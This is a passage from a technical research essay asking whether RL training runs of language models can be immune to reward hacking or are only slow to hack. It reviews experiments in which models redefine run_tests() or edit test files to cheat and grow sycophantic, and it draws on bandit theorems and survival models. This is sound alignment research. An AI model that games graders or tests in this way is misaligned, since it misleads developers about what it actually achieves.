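The runs in *Steering RL Training* that didn't hack are weak evidence for immunity. Most of them had an intervention that changed the reward for hacking, and they lasted only about twice as long as it takes a run without an intervention to start hacking. If a perfectly accurate monitor penalises every hack, hacking never increases the reward, so any immunity is a property of the training recipe rather than of the individual run.

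We would also expect the all-or-nothing pattern if every run eventually hacked, as long as hacking spread quickly once it began. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the word "silver" went from nearly absent to appearing in half of responses in about 20 steps. If runs begin hacking at different times over several hundred steps, and the behavior takes only 20 steps to spread in each, stopping every run at the same step will catch few of them partway through.

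The pattern did not appear in the medical chat environment, where the exploit is to agree with a patient's wrong suggestion. The model already did this some of the time before training, and hacking increased gradually. The researchers therefore measured how often each model hacked instead of counting the runs that did. Sharp splits may be specific to rare exploits, where a few early samples matter more.

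### Clean runs without an intervention

The best evidence for lasting immunity comes from the runs without a monitor in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the same loophole, but with ten seeds and for 400 steps. They used three sets of 992 problems, on which the model's initial success rate was 20%, 38% or 49%. All ten runs on the hardest set hacked, but only six of the ten on the easiest set did, and hacking started about 70 steps later there on average.

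To check whether easy problems only delay hacking, Wong, Engels and Nanda continued the runs on the easiest set to step 800. They found only minor differences in hacking and performance on their test problems. They didn't extend the other runs, because of the cost.

The four clean runs probably did not avoid hacking just because they happened not to sample the exploit. At 256 rollouts a step, each run produced about 102,000 rollouts in its first 400 steps. At its original rate of 0.09%, the exploit would have appeared about 90 times in each run, and at a tenth of that rate, about nine times. Either training made the exploit rarer, or the exploit appeared repeatedly without becoming dominant, and either could make a run immune.

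The extension also counts against the simplest model in which every run eventually hacks, one with a constant hazard. If that hazard leaves 40% of runs clean after 400 steps, each clean run has a 40% chance of lasting another 400. The chance that all four do is 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. If none of them started hacking, as the small differences suggest, their hazard was probably below the initial average by then. It may have fallen to zero, or these four runs may have had a low hazard all along.

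The 60% is imprecise because it comes from only ten runs, and the true share that would hack by step 400 could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The threshold for hacking also depends on difficulty, because the researchers count a run as hacking when hacks outnumber correct answers. A run with 30% hacks counts as hacking if 20% of its answers are correct, but not if 45% are. This probably matters less for runs that hack on nearly everything, but it makes the easy set look somewhat safer than it would under a fixed threshold.

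The additional 400 steps may also have been less informative than the first 400. At 16 problems a step, the policy goes through the whole set every 62 steps, so by step 400 it had seen each problem about six times. Further passes over problems it always solves or always fails produce no update. If the learning rate had also fallen close to zero by then, even a susceptible run would have changed very little. New problems could restart learning and give the policy another chance to learn the exploit.

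Honest success doesn't always stop a model from learning an exploit, either. In the medical chat environment, a correct answer earns 1.0 and agreeing with the patient's mistake earns only 0.5, yet the model still became more sycophantic. Half a point is better than nothing on a question it can't answer. Similarly, the model initially failed about half the time on even the easiest coding set, so a hack would have raised its reward on many attempts. Honest learning would have to cover nearly all the problems, or make the exploit very rare, before the incentive to hack disappeared.

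Easy problems may protect a run only while it trains on them, which would fit how early hacking began in Deng and colleagues' easy-first runs. A run that looks immune on an easy set could therefore become susceptible when a developer moves on to harder problems.

### Models that did not hack

When every run of a recipe stays clean, the recipe could be immune or the horizon could be too short. The horizon seems to have been too short for one recipe in Deng and colleagues' dataset, which lowered the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The median onset in any five of its ten runs exactly matched the median in the other five. Onsets normally vary far too much for that, so all ten runs probably reached the horizon without hacking and had the horizon recorded as their onset.

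Slower learning alone could explain why these runs didn't hack, without assuming they were immune. If onset is inversely proportional to the learning rate, an onset that would normally come at step 80 to 100 moves to about step 190 to 230. The runs of this model size lasted 193 steps on average, so they could have ended before hacking began.

EleutherAI's failure to get Qwen 3 models to hack is harder to interpret. Its environment, djinn, has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The researchers tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The 8B and 14B models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

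EleutherAI tracked the gap between the reward from the flawed grader and the reward from a secure one. In the training run it shows, the gap was still growing, about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Some of the gap came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed grader missed, so its growth is not clear evidence that the model was slowly learning to hack.

A later test suggests why learning was slow. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Qwen could find new kinds of exploit, but training on other kinds rarely led it to look for them without being told. In an environment with 26 kinds of exploit, success with one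 would then do little to encourage the rest. The `run_tests()` environment has the same loophole in every problem, which may be why the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to hack there so reliably.

In *Countdown-Code*, the model must combine a set of numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and one with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task.

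The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions (fewer than 200) cheated. The fine-tuned models still started with a hacking rate near zero, but several that had not learned to hack before began to do so within 100 steps. Hacking peaked at 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero, and the model came to solve about 78% of the problems honestly.

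This looks more like a failure to discover the exploit than immunity to it. The training settings imply at most 625 steps and about 160,000 rollouts per run, so a model whose chance of cheating on any given rollout was well below one in 160,000 might never have tried it. A few examples were enough to get the model to try cheating, and reinforcement learning then made it more frequent. Without those examples, a run might still have found the exploit eventually, but that could have taken far more training than is practical.

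Llama3.1-8B is the best candidate for real resistance, because its hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. A smaller relative, Llama3.2-3B, gives reason for caution, though. Its rate was below 20% after the first round of fine-tuning, but reached about 80% when the researchers used 2,000 examples, whether 5%, 10% or 20% of them contained cheating. The percentage affected only how quickly the rate rose. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheating examples and reached 45–52% with the higher percentages. A run can therefore settle at an intermediate rate, so runs don't divide simply into hacking and immune ones.

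*Countdown-Code* compares different combinations of models and training data. It offers good evidence that the starting model matters, but it has only one curve for each combination, so it can't show that two runs of the same recipe would end differently.

### Whether a policy has to try the exploit

These experiments don't show whether a policy must keep exploring until it finds every exploit. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it doesn't have to. The essay is mainly about reward tampering, in which an agent seizes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, but the argument also applies to ordinary exploits.

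Turner gives the example of a robot that receives reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Reward strengthens the patterns of thought and action that led to it, so the robot gets better at noticing rubbish and putting it away. It may later work out that pressing a certain button would also produce reward. But its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press buttons for reward, and pressing this one could change it into an agent that no longer clears up rubbish. A robot that wants the rubbish cleared therefore has a reason not to press the button.

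Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that they assume a kind of exploration that no real agent does. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes those values back to the situations that lead there. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value eventually reaches the learner's current position, and the best policy is to travel there and take it. People can avoid addiction because they don't have to try every drug, and an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

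Turner concedes that if the robot happens to press the button early in training, the reward will make it more likely to press it again. Turner's solution is to keep the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. On this view, immunity depends on what happens before the agent's habits and goals have formed.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a policy that chooses actions because they lead to reward will tend to outperform one that just tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought this gave too little weight to incomplete exploration. An agent could come to want the task done while reward and success still coincide, then deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano answered that this would require the reward to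 match the task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

Lukas Finnveden replied that which side is right likely depends on how often reward and the intended task differ. If they differ only in rare, extreme situations, such as seizing the reward mechanism, an agent might never learn to pursue reward itself. If they differ slightly all the time, training will keep favouring policies that exploit the difference. Richard Ngo added that an agent doesn't need to avoid exploration deliberately, because it could settle on other goals before training converges.

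People also disagree about which algorithms the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which learn directly from sampled actions without planning through a model of the world. GRPO is one of these methods.

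Finnveden's distinction supports Christiano's view in the case of the `run_tests()` loophole. The loophole is present in every problem, and the starting policy finds it by chance every few steps, so training has many early chances to reinforce it. Deliberate avoidance probably doesn't explain the four clean runs on easy problems, since the researchers trained a small model to answer without written reasoning. Ngo's version fits those runs better, because a policy could learn to solve problems honestly without ever recognising that it had an alternative. Turner's argument is stronger for exploits that take a long series of deliberate steps, which a policy is unlikely to complete by accident.

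## Whether learning keeps the exploit within reach

A run can't learn an exploit that it never samples, and training changes how often the policy samples it. As a policy learns to solve its problems honestly, most other behaviours become rarer, usually including the exploit. Every run keeps sampling the exploit if this decline is slow enough, but if it is too fast, some runs sample the exploit for the last time early in training and others never sample it. Much of the dispute over whether some runs are immune is therefore about how fast the exploit becomes rarer.

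### Adding up the chances

Let p_t be the chance that a run samples the exploit at step t, given everything that has happened in it so far. The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, a result from probability theory, says that the run samples the exploit infinitely often, with probability 1, if p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … grows without limit, and only a finite number of times if the sum is finite. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses the lemma to study whether a simple learner ever stops trying its best option.

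Suppose p_t = 1/(t + 1), so that the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of missing the exploit at every one of the first N steps is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1)

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. After 9 steps, 10% of runs have yet to sample the exploit, and after 999 steps only 0.1% have. The fraction goes to 0.

If instead p_t = 1/(t + 1)², the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the chance of missing the exploit every time is

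3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · … · N(N + 2)/(N + 1)² = (N + 2)/(2(N + 1))

The probability that a run has not yet sampled the exploit is about 55% after 10 steps and 50.05% after 1,000, and it tends to 1/2. Half of all runs therefore never sample the exploit, and most of the others sample it within the first few steps.

In real training, p_t depends on what the policy has already sampled, so the sum can be infinite in one run of a recipe and finite in another. Early luck could make some runs immune in this way.

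The lemma covers only sampling, but to hack, a run must also amplify the exploit after sampling it. A run could sample the exploit infinitely often without learning it if the exploit never earns more reward than the other rollouts. A run with a finite sum could still hack if one of its few samples came early and set off a rapid rise in the exploit's probability.

### How a learner can settle too soon

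Most of the theorems about how fast probabilities fall concern multi-armed bandits, the simplest setting for reinforcement learning. A bandit has a short list of actions, or "arms", each with its own average reward. The learner picks an arm, sees a reward, updates its policy and picks again. In the case of hacking, the exploit is the arm with the highest average reward, and honest work is an arm with a lower one. The policy is usually a softmax, which gives each arm a parameter θ(a) and a probability equal to e^θ(a) divided by the sum of e^θ over all arms, so an arm's probability can shrink towards 0 but never reach it.

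*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that natural policy gradient, a popular learner, can choose the wrong arm forever. It divides the ordinary update by the probability of the arm it has just sampled, so its steps don't shrink as the policy becomes more certain. It also subtracts a fixed baseline from each reward, so an arm becomes more likely when its reward is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

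Chung and colleagues' simplest example has two arms, which pay 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Even the worthless arm pays more than the baseline, so choosing it makes the learner more likely to choose it again. They proved that, with positive probability, the learner chooses this arm at every step forever. They also simulated 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The learner settled on the worthless arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

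More sensible baselines than −1 can cause the same problem. With three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises the noise in the updates can be lower than 0.7. Choosing the middle arm then reinforces it, and some runs settle on it. This example is closer to hacking, since a policy that gets 0.7 for decent honest work might never learn an exploit that gets 1. Chung and colleagues found similar behaviour outside bandits, in a grid of four rooms where the largest reward was in the room farthest from the start. With low baselines, the policy became nearly deterministic sooner and tended to get stuck before finding the largest reward.

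Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, gave a general explanation based on what they call the committal rate. Imagine that a learner happens to sample the same arm, a, at every step. The probability of that arm, π_t(a), rises towards 1, and the probability left for all the other arms, 1 − π_t(a), shrinks. If the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/t^α, the committal rate is α. More exactly:

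κ(a) = the supremum of all α ≥ 0 for which t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows

A learner can be certain to reach the best arm only if its committal rate on every worse arm is at most 1. At a rate of 2, the chance of trying another arm during a streak on a worse one falls like 1/t². The sum of these chances over time is finite, so the streak might never end. At a rate of 1, the chance falls like 1/t and the sum is infinite, so the streak is certain to end. Natural policy gradient without a suitable baseline has an infinite committal rate because the chance of trying another arm shrinks exponentially.

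Plain softmax policy gradient, the bandit version of REINFORCE, has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update includes the factor 1 − π(a), so the steps get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. Suppose there are two arms, and the policy samples the same one at every step, with reward r and learning rate η. Let q be the probability of the other arm. Each step widens the gap between the two parameters by 2ηrq, and q shrinks roughly as e^(−gap). So q falls by about 2ηrq² per step, which gives q ≈ 1/(2ηrt) after many steps. The sum of q over the first t steps therefore grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

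A low committal rate isn't enough for a learner to converge on the best arm, because a learner that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 and never converges on that arm.

Mei and colleagues also proved that some learners face a trade-off between speed and certainty. These learners commit to the best arm at the same rate as to at least one worse arm, because they can't tell soon enough from the samples which is better. Such a learner either is certain to reach the best arm but closes the gap no faster than 1/t, or can converge faster but has some chance of settling on the wrong arm. The theorem also assumes positive rewards without noise, a single best arm, and that sampling the best arm every time makes the learner at least as likely to choose it as any other sampling history would.

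Mei and colleagues use the trade-off to explain why practical algorithms are so sensitive to the random seed. Researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used algorithm, as a form of natural policy gradient, so by this explanation the updates that make it fast would also make some seeds fail. GRPO uses PPO's clipped update, which suggests it might also leave some runs permanently stuck.

But GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which is a noisy estimate of the policy's current average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 when it subtracts the policy's actual average and its learning rate is suitably controlled. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so that no arm's probability falls faster than 1/t. Because GRPO uses a similar baseline, the theorems about failure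 don't establish that it can get permanently stuck. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and clips its updates, so this theorem doesn't rule that out.

Forced exploration also solves the problem. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient finds the best arm if the learner samples every arm with a minimum probability that falls more slowly than 1/√t. This is easy with three arms but hard with a language model, where the arms are all the texts it could write.

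### Learners that always recover

The theorem most favourable to the view that every run hacks is in *Small steps no more*, which proves that plain softmax policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. An earlier result, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), needed a learning rate below a limit that depends on the problem. That limit is about 0.00007 for the four-arm bandit used as a test in the newer paper.

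The key step is to show that the learner can't sample one arm forever. Suppose that from some point on it did. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the probabilities of the other arms would then have a finite sum over time. Each update to the favoured arm's parameter is proportional to the combined probability of the others, so that parameter could rise only by a finite total amount. The other parameters would stay finite too. But then every arm's probability would stay above some positive number, which would make the sum infinite, a contradiction. So the learner always returns to at least one other arm, and further arguments show that it ends up favouring the best arm.

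A run can take a very long time to end up on the best arm. In the four-arm test, the researchers ran ten seeds at each of four learning rates for a million steps. At rates of 1 and 10, every run found the best arm quickly. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck at the end, and another recovered after a long period with almost no progress. At 1,000, three of the ten were still stuck at the end.

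Baudry, Johnson and colleagues measured this much more precisely in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, using 10,000 runs per setting. In their two-arm bandit, each arm gives a reward of either +1 or −1. The better arm averages 0.1 and the other averages 0. The table shows the share of runs whose total loss relative to always choosing the better arm was greater than the expected loss from choosing at random.

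| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 steps | Failed after 10,000 steps | Failed after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the gap) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (equal to the gap) | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (twice the gap) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 (five times the gap) | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The theorem guarantees that every run in this table eventually learns, so none is immune. But at the highest learning rate, quadrupling the length of training got only about a fifth of the failed runs to learn.

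Baudry and colleagues conjecture that, on difficult bandits, the failure rate after t steps declines in proportion to t^(−gap/η), where η is the learning rate. The table fits this well. At the highest learning rate, the formula predicts that 76% of the failures at 5,000 steps will remain at 20,000, and 78% do. When the learning rate is twice the gap, it predicts 50%, and the actual figure is 47%. If the pattern continued at the highest learning rate, reducing failures from 15.5% at 20,000 steps to 1% would take about 18 billion steps, almost 900,000 times as long, so the failing runs would be immune for any practical purpose.

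In a second experiment with ten arms, most runs either succeeded fully or failed badly. At the highest learning rate, about 30% failed. The all-or-nothing pattern in hacking experiments could therefore appear even if every run would eventually learn the exploit.

These theorems have limits. Lattimore (2026) notes in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that the long-run guarantee depends on unspecified, problem-specific constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate a number of steps. Baudry and colleagues also show that keeping losses low requires a smaller learning rate when there are more arms, which is discouraging for a learner with as many options as a language model. And the proofs give each arm its own parameter, whereas all of a language model's behaviours share parameters. An update on one problem can therefore make the exploit more or less likely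 on every other problem, even if the policy didn't sample the exploit.

### When the exploit only ties

The guarantee in *Small steps no more* also assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. The researchers believe that their algorithm works without this assumption but have not proved it. Even if they are right, a run could reach the highest reward without learning the exploit when honest solutions score just as high.

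In many hacking experiments, including those of Deng and colleagues, the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward on problems the policy can solve.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse this situation for language models. They were interested in why training makes models less varied, and their "correct" outputs are simply whatever the grader accepts, which would include hacks. Any policy that produces only accepted outputs gets the maximum reward, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its probability over thousands. What decides between them is the history of sampling. If y₁ and y₂ are two accepted outputs, or two groups of outputs that use the same strategy, then the expected change in their log-ratio at each step is

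E[Δ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))] = η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

where K is the number of rollouts per problem and A⁺ is the weight that GRPO gives an accepted rollout. The more common output gains on the rarer one, and the gain grows as the difference widens.

Reinforcement usually favours honest work over hacking because the policy samples honest solutions more often. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time and uses the exploit 0.09% of the time. A group of sixteen rollouts would contain an average of 3.2 honest solutions and about 0.014 exploits, so honest solutions would get more than 200 times as much reinforcement. When Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated policy with equal probability on every output, GRPO amplified whichever accepted output it happened to sample more often, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one. Luck can therefore create lasting differences between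 runs, but mainly when the competing behaviours are about equally common, and an exploit that starts at 0.09% is far rarer than the honest solutions it competes with.

The formula leaves out one advantage of the exploit. Each problem needs a different honest solution, but the same exploit often works on all of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the most common answer in a group earns the reward. It proves that when prompts share a parameter for some outcome, reinforcing that outcome on one batch makes it more likely on every prompt. Similarly, each time an exploit like redefining `run_tests()` succeeds on one problem, it could become more likely on the others.

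Most of the pressure towards the exploit must then come from problems the policy can't solve, where only the exploit earns reward. The hazard depends on how often the exploit appears on these problems. With 256 rollouts a step, an exploit rate of 0.09%, and half the problems unsolvable for the policy, the exploit appears on one of them about once every nine steps. If the policy improves until it can't solve only a tenth of the problems, and the exploit rate halves, that falls to about once every 87 steps.

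Some runs could be immune to an exploit even if they never stop sampling it. Suppose that the exploit's probability and the share of unsolved problems both fall in proportion to 1/t. The exploit's probabilities have an infinite sum, so every run samples it infinitely often. But the probability of sampling it on an unsolved problem, where it would have an advantage, falls in proportion to 1/t². Those probabilities have a finite sum, so some runs would never sample the exploit on an unsolved problem and would never learn it.

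If some problems always remain too hard to solve, the share of unsolved problems stops falling and the argument fails. This fits Wong, Engels and Nanda's finding that more runs hacked on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

### Groups that teach nothing

A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward adds nothing to a GRPO update. When rewards are all or nothing, and each of G rollouts earns the reward with probability p, the chance of this is

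p^G + (1 − p)^G

Here p is the probability that an attempt earns the reward, whether through an honest solution or an exploit. A group of sixteen attempts gives no signal when all of them earn the same reward. On an unsolvable problem, where only the exploit earns the reward, this happens in 98.6% of groups if p is 0.09%. It almost never happens at p = 50%, but it happens in 44% of groups when the policy gets the problem right 95% of the time, and in 85% when it gets it right 99% of the time.

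Training can make groups that give no signal much more common. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, trained a model to choose which of four software tools would help answer a genetics question. There were only sixteen possible combinations, so they could calculate exactly how often a group of six would give no signal. The rate was 0.2% for a policy that chose at random and 20.8% after GRPO training. Under the coarser reward they used for training, the rate after training was 79.6%. On one question, the trained policy gave 98% of its probability to a single combination, so it rarely sampled the others.

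Groups without a signal prevent the policy from learning a tied exploit on problems it has mastered, but they also stop it from moving further away from the exploit. If nothing else changed the policy, the exploit would stay at whatever probability it had reached, and any constant probability above zero adds up to infinity over endless training.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* describes the extreme case, in which a policy always gives the same answer. Every group then has identical rewards, so the policy can never leave this state, which is called absorbing. Strictly, the state is absorbing only if every other answer has a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never reaches. A policy that is 99.99% certain will occasionally sample a different answer, and learning resumes if that answer earns a different reward. An exploit that earns the same reward as the usual answer gives no signal,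 so it can't restart learning by itself.

### Behaviours too rare to be sampled

An update can also make the exploit rarer when the exploit isn't among the sampled attempts. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so when training reinforces the sampled behaviours, the others lose probability. If honest solutions rise from 30% to 90% and all other behaviours keep their relative shares, the total for those others falls from 70% to 10%, and an exploit at 0.1% falls to about 0.014%.

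Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group gives a signal but misses a particular rare behaviour that the grader accepts. If μ is the probability of any accepted rollout, τ is the part of it that belongs to the rare behaviour, and N is the size of the group, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For an exploit at τ = 0.1% on a problem where μ is 30%, the chance that a group changes the policy without including the exploit is 42% with groups of 2, 93% with groups of 8 and 97% with groups of 32. It falls only in much larger groups, to 36% at 1,024. Very small groups do little harm to rare behaviours because they often give no signal, and very large groups usually include those behaviours. At the intermediate sizes people normally use, most groups change the policy without including the exploit.

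Plyusov and colleagues tested the effect of group size by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. They measured how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right. The second measure shows whether the model can still reach its rarer solutions.

| Group size | One attempt right | At least one of 256 right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
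| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

With groups of 8, training more than tripled the accuracy of single attempts, yet the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than before because it had become worse at reaching some solutions it could originally find. Correct solutions that the original model rarely produced became less likely after training, and the drop was smallest with groups of 2 and largest with groups of 8 and 16.

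This is good evidence that training can make rare behaviours even less likely, but the behaviours here were correct solutions, not exploits. They are most like an exploit on problems the policy can already solve, where the exploit has no advantage, whereas an exploit on unsolved problems has much less competition. The experiment also can't show how the decline continues over longer training, which determines whether the sum is finite.

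Lochab and colleagues go further and call the loss irreversible once a behaviour's probability is far below 1/K, since the policy will then almost never sample it. This is right for a single step. With K = 16, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.0016% chance of appearing in a group. But if its probability stops falling, it is nearly certain to appear over enough groups. At 16 groups a step, the expected wait would be about 3,900 steps. Most experiments on hacking are shorter than that, but a long run could reach it, so "irreversible" is too strong without evidence that the probability keeps falling.

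### Entropy, the KL penalty and the learning rate

Several ordinary training settings affect how common the exploit remains and how strongly the policy learns from it. They can raise one of these parts of the hazard while lowering the other.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different outputs. It normally falls during training as the policy concentrates on what earns reward. If honest work is what earns reward, the exploit becomes rarer and the hazard falls. To slow the decline in entropy, some developers add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping outputs varied.

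With an entropy bonus, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where R is the output's reward and τ now stands for the weight of the bonus. Outputs with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and no output gets zero. Lochab and colleagues therefore find that a small entropy bonus favours a policy that spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the outputs the grader accepts, which would include an exploit. In theory, the bonus raises the hazard and rules out permanent immunity, because p_t can't fall to zero. But a language model has so many possible outputs that the minimum could be too low to matter in practice.

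The KL penalty holds the policy near the starting model, which keeps rare behaviours available but limits how common they can become. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the exploit on an unsolvable problem starts at 0.09% and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, the optimal policy hacks 95% of the time with β = 0.1, 12% with β = 0.2 and 0.7% with β = 0.5. GRPO's normalisation would change these figures, but a larger β would still mean less hacking.

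A weak penalty can therefore raise the hazard by keeping the exploit likely enough to be sampled. A strong penalty can keep a run from ever reaching a 50% threshold for hacking, even though the policy never stops sampling the exploit. Under a 2% threshold, the run at β = 0.2 would still count as hacking. Every run of the recipe would share this immunity at the 50% threshold, and would lose it if a developer reduced the penalty.

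Plyusov and colleagues compared these settings using groups of 8. With ordinary GRPO, the model solved 64.1% of problems in at least one of 256 attempts. An entropy bonus raised this to 69.5% and a KL penalty to 72.0%, with almost no change in the accuracy of single attempts. A lower learning rate raised it to 69.2%.

The learning rate affects the hazard in two ways. At a high rate, a few lucky hacks can start a takeoff, but a few honest successes can also make the policy settle on honest solutions. The bandit results suggest that high rates leave more runs stuck on whatever they found early. A low rate keeps the exploit within reach for longer but slows its growth once it appears. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the policy samples the exploit before or after learning to do the task well.

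When the learning rate decays during training, later steps change the policy less. Many schedules lower the rate linearly to zero. The sum of the rate over the whole run roughly measures how far the policy can move, and under such a schedule only a quarter of that total remains at the halfway point and 4% after 80% of the steps. The exploit may still appear as often by then, but each appearance changes the policy very little, so the hazard falls towards zero whatever the policy has learned.

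Learning can continue indefinitely while the learning rate decays. For two-arm bandits where the gap between the arms is unknown, Baudry and colleagues recommend a rate proportional to √(log t / t). The sum of this rate over time grows without limit, so the learner can always move further. A rate that falls linearly to zero has a finite sum, and a run that hasn't hacked by the time the rate reaches zero won't start, because it has stopped learning.

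## Whether a flat survival curve can tell the two views apart

Training runs that haven't hacked could be slow rather than immune, like the bandit learners that were still stuck after a million steps. A survival curve can become almost flat even if every run would eventually hack, so an experimenter could easily mistake slow runs for immune ones.

### Runs that differ only in speed

Suppose half the runs of a recipe have a hazard of 2% per step and the other half 0.1%. By step 200, about 98% of the high-hazard runs have hacked, but only 18% of the low-hazard ones. The average hazard among runs that haven't hacked has dropped from 1.05% to 0.14%, although no run's hazard has changed. The survival curve falls to 42% in the first 200 steps, but only to 34% in the next 200. It then keeps falling at the rate of the low-hazard runs, reaching 7% at step 2,000.

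The same thing happens in cancer trials. As Healthcare Economist's *Cancer Econometrics* (2024) explains, patients with the worst prognosis are likely to die first, so the hazard among the rest can fall even if the treatment cures nobody.

Statisticians usually let the hazard vary continuously instead of in two groups. They multiply a common hazard b by a frailty z, a positive number that differs from run to run and averages 1. A run with frailty z has a probability of exp(−z·b·t) of reaching step t without hacking. If the frailties follow a gamma distribution with variance a, averaging over all runs gives

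S(t) = (1 + a·b·t)^(−1/a)

This curve keeps falling toward zero because a gamma frailty is never exactly zero. The average hazard among the remaining runs falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, just too slowly to leave any runs immune. With a = 2, halving the share of clean runs eventually requires quadrupling the number of steps.

In the ten-run example, 40% of runs were clean at step 200. Many gamma frailty curves pass through that point:

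| Step | Not yet hacked, a = 1 | Not yet hacked, a = 2 | Not yet hacked, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 4% | 16% |

Under the frailty model, the share of runs that haven't reward hacked by step 2,000 can be almost anywhere between the constant-hazard model's 0.01% and the cure model's 40%, depending on how much the runs differ. With a = 5, that share drops by only five percentage points between steps 200 and 400, which is an average of half a run in every ten.

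These curves fit the early steps badly. With a = 2, about a third of runs would hack by step 50, but none did in the example. A common hazard that starts low and rises would fix this without creating a floor.

Frailty also weakens the best evidence for immunity, which comes from the four runs on easy problems that Wong, Engels and Nanda continued from step 400 to step 800. With gamma frailty and a = 2, a run that is clean at step 400 has a 74% chance of still being clean at step 800, so all four would stay clean about 30% of the time, compared with 2.6% under a constant hazard. Their staying clean is therefore very weak evidence that they are immune rather than slow to hack.

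Bandit results give some reason to take such slow curves seriously. The failure rate that Baudry and colleagues conjecture, proportional to t^(−gap/η), has the same form as the tail of a gamma frailty curve, with a equal to the learning rate η divided by the gap. Their runs all started out identical, so a run can acquire its frailty during training.

### Two other ways to get a floor

The gamma model assumes that every run has some hazard. The statistician Odd Aalen developed a frailty model without this assumption, based on the compound Poisson distribution. In his model, an individual's frailty is the sum of a random number of contributions, each of random size. The number of contributions has a Poisson distribution with mean ρ, so a fraction e^(−ρ) of individuals receive none. Their hazard is zero, so they are immune.

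With ρ = 0.92, 40% of runs would be immune and the other 60% would have a wide range of hazards. The contributions could represent lucky early samples of the exploit. This model allows some clean runs to be immune and others to be slow to reward hack, which may be more realistic than either view alone.

A survival curve can level off above zero even if all runs are alike. Defective distributions model this with a hazard that is the same for every run but fades so quickly that its total over all steps is finite. In the Gompertz version, the hazard at step t is b·e^(−ct), and a fraction e^(−b/c) of runs never hack. If 40% of runs have not hacked by step 200 and the hazard halves every 50 steps, about 38% never hack. If the hazard halves every 200 steps, the same 40% at step 200 implies that only 16% never hack.

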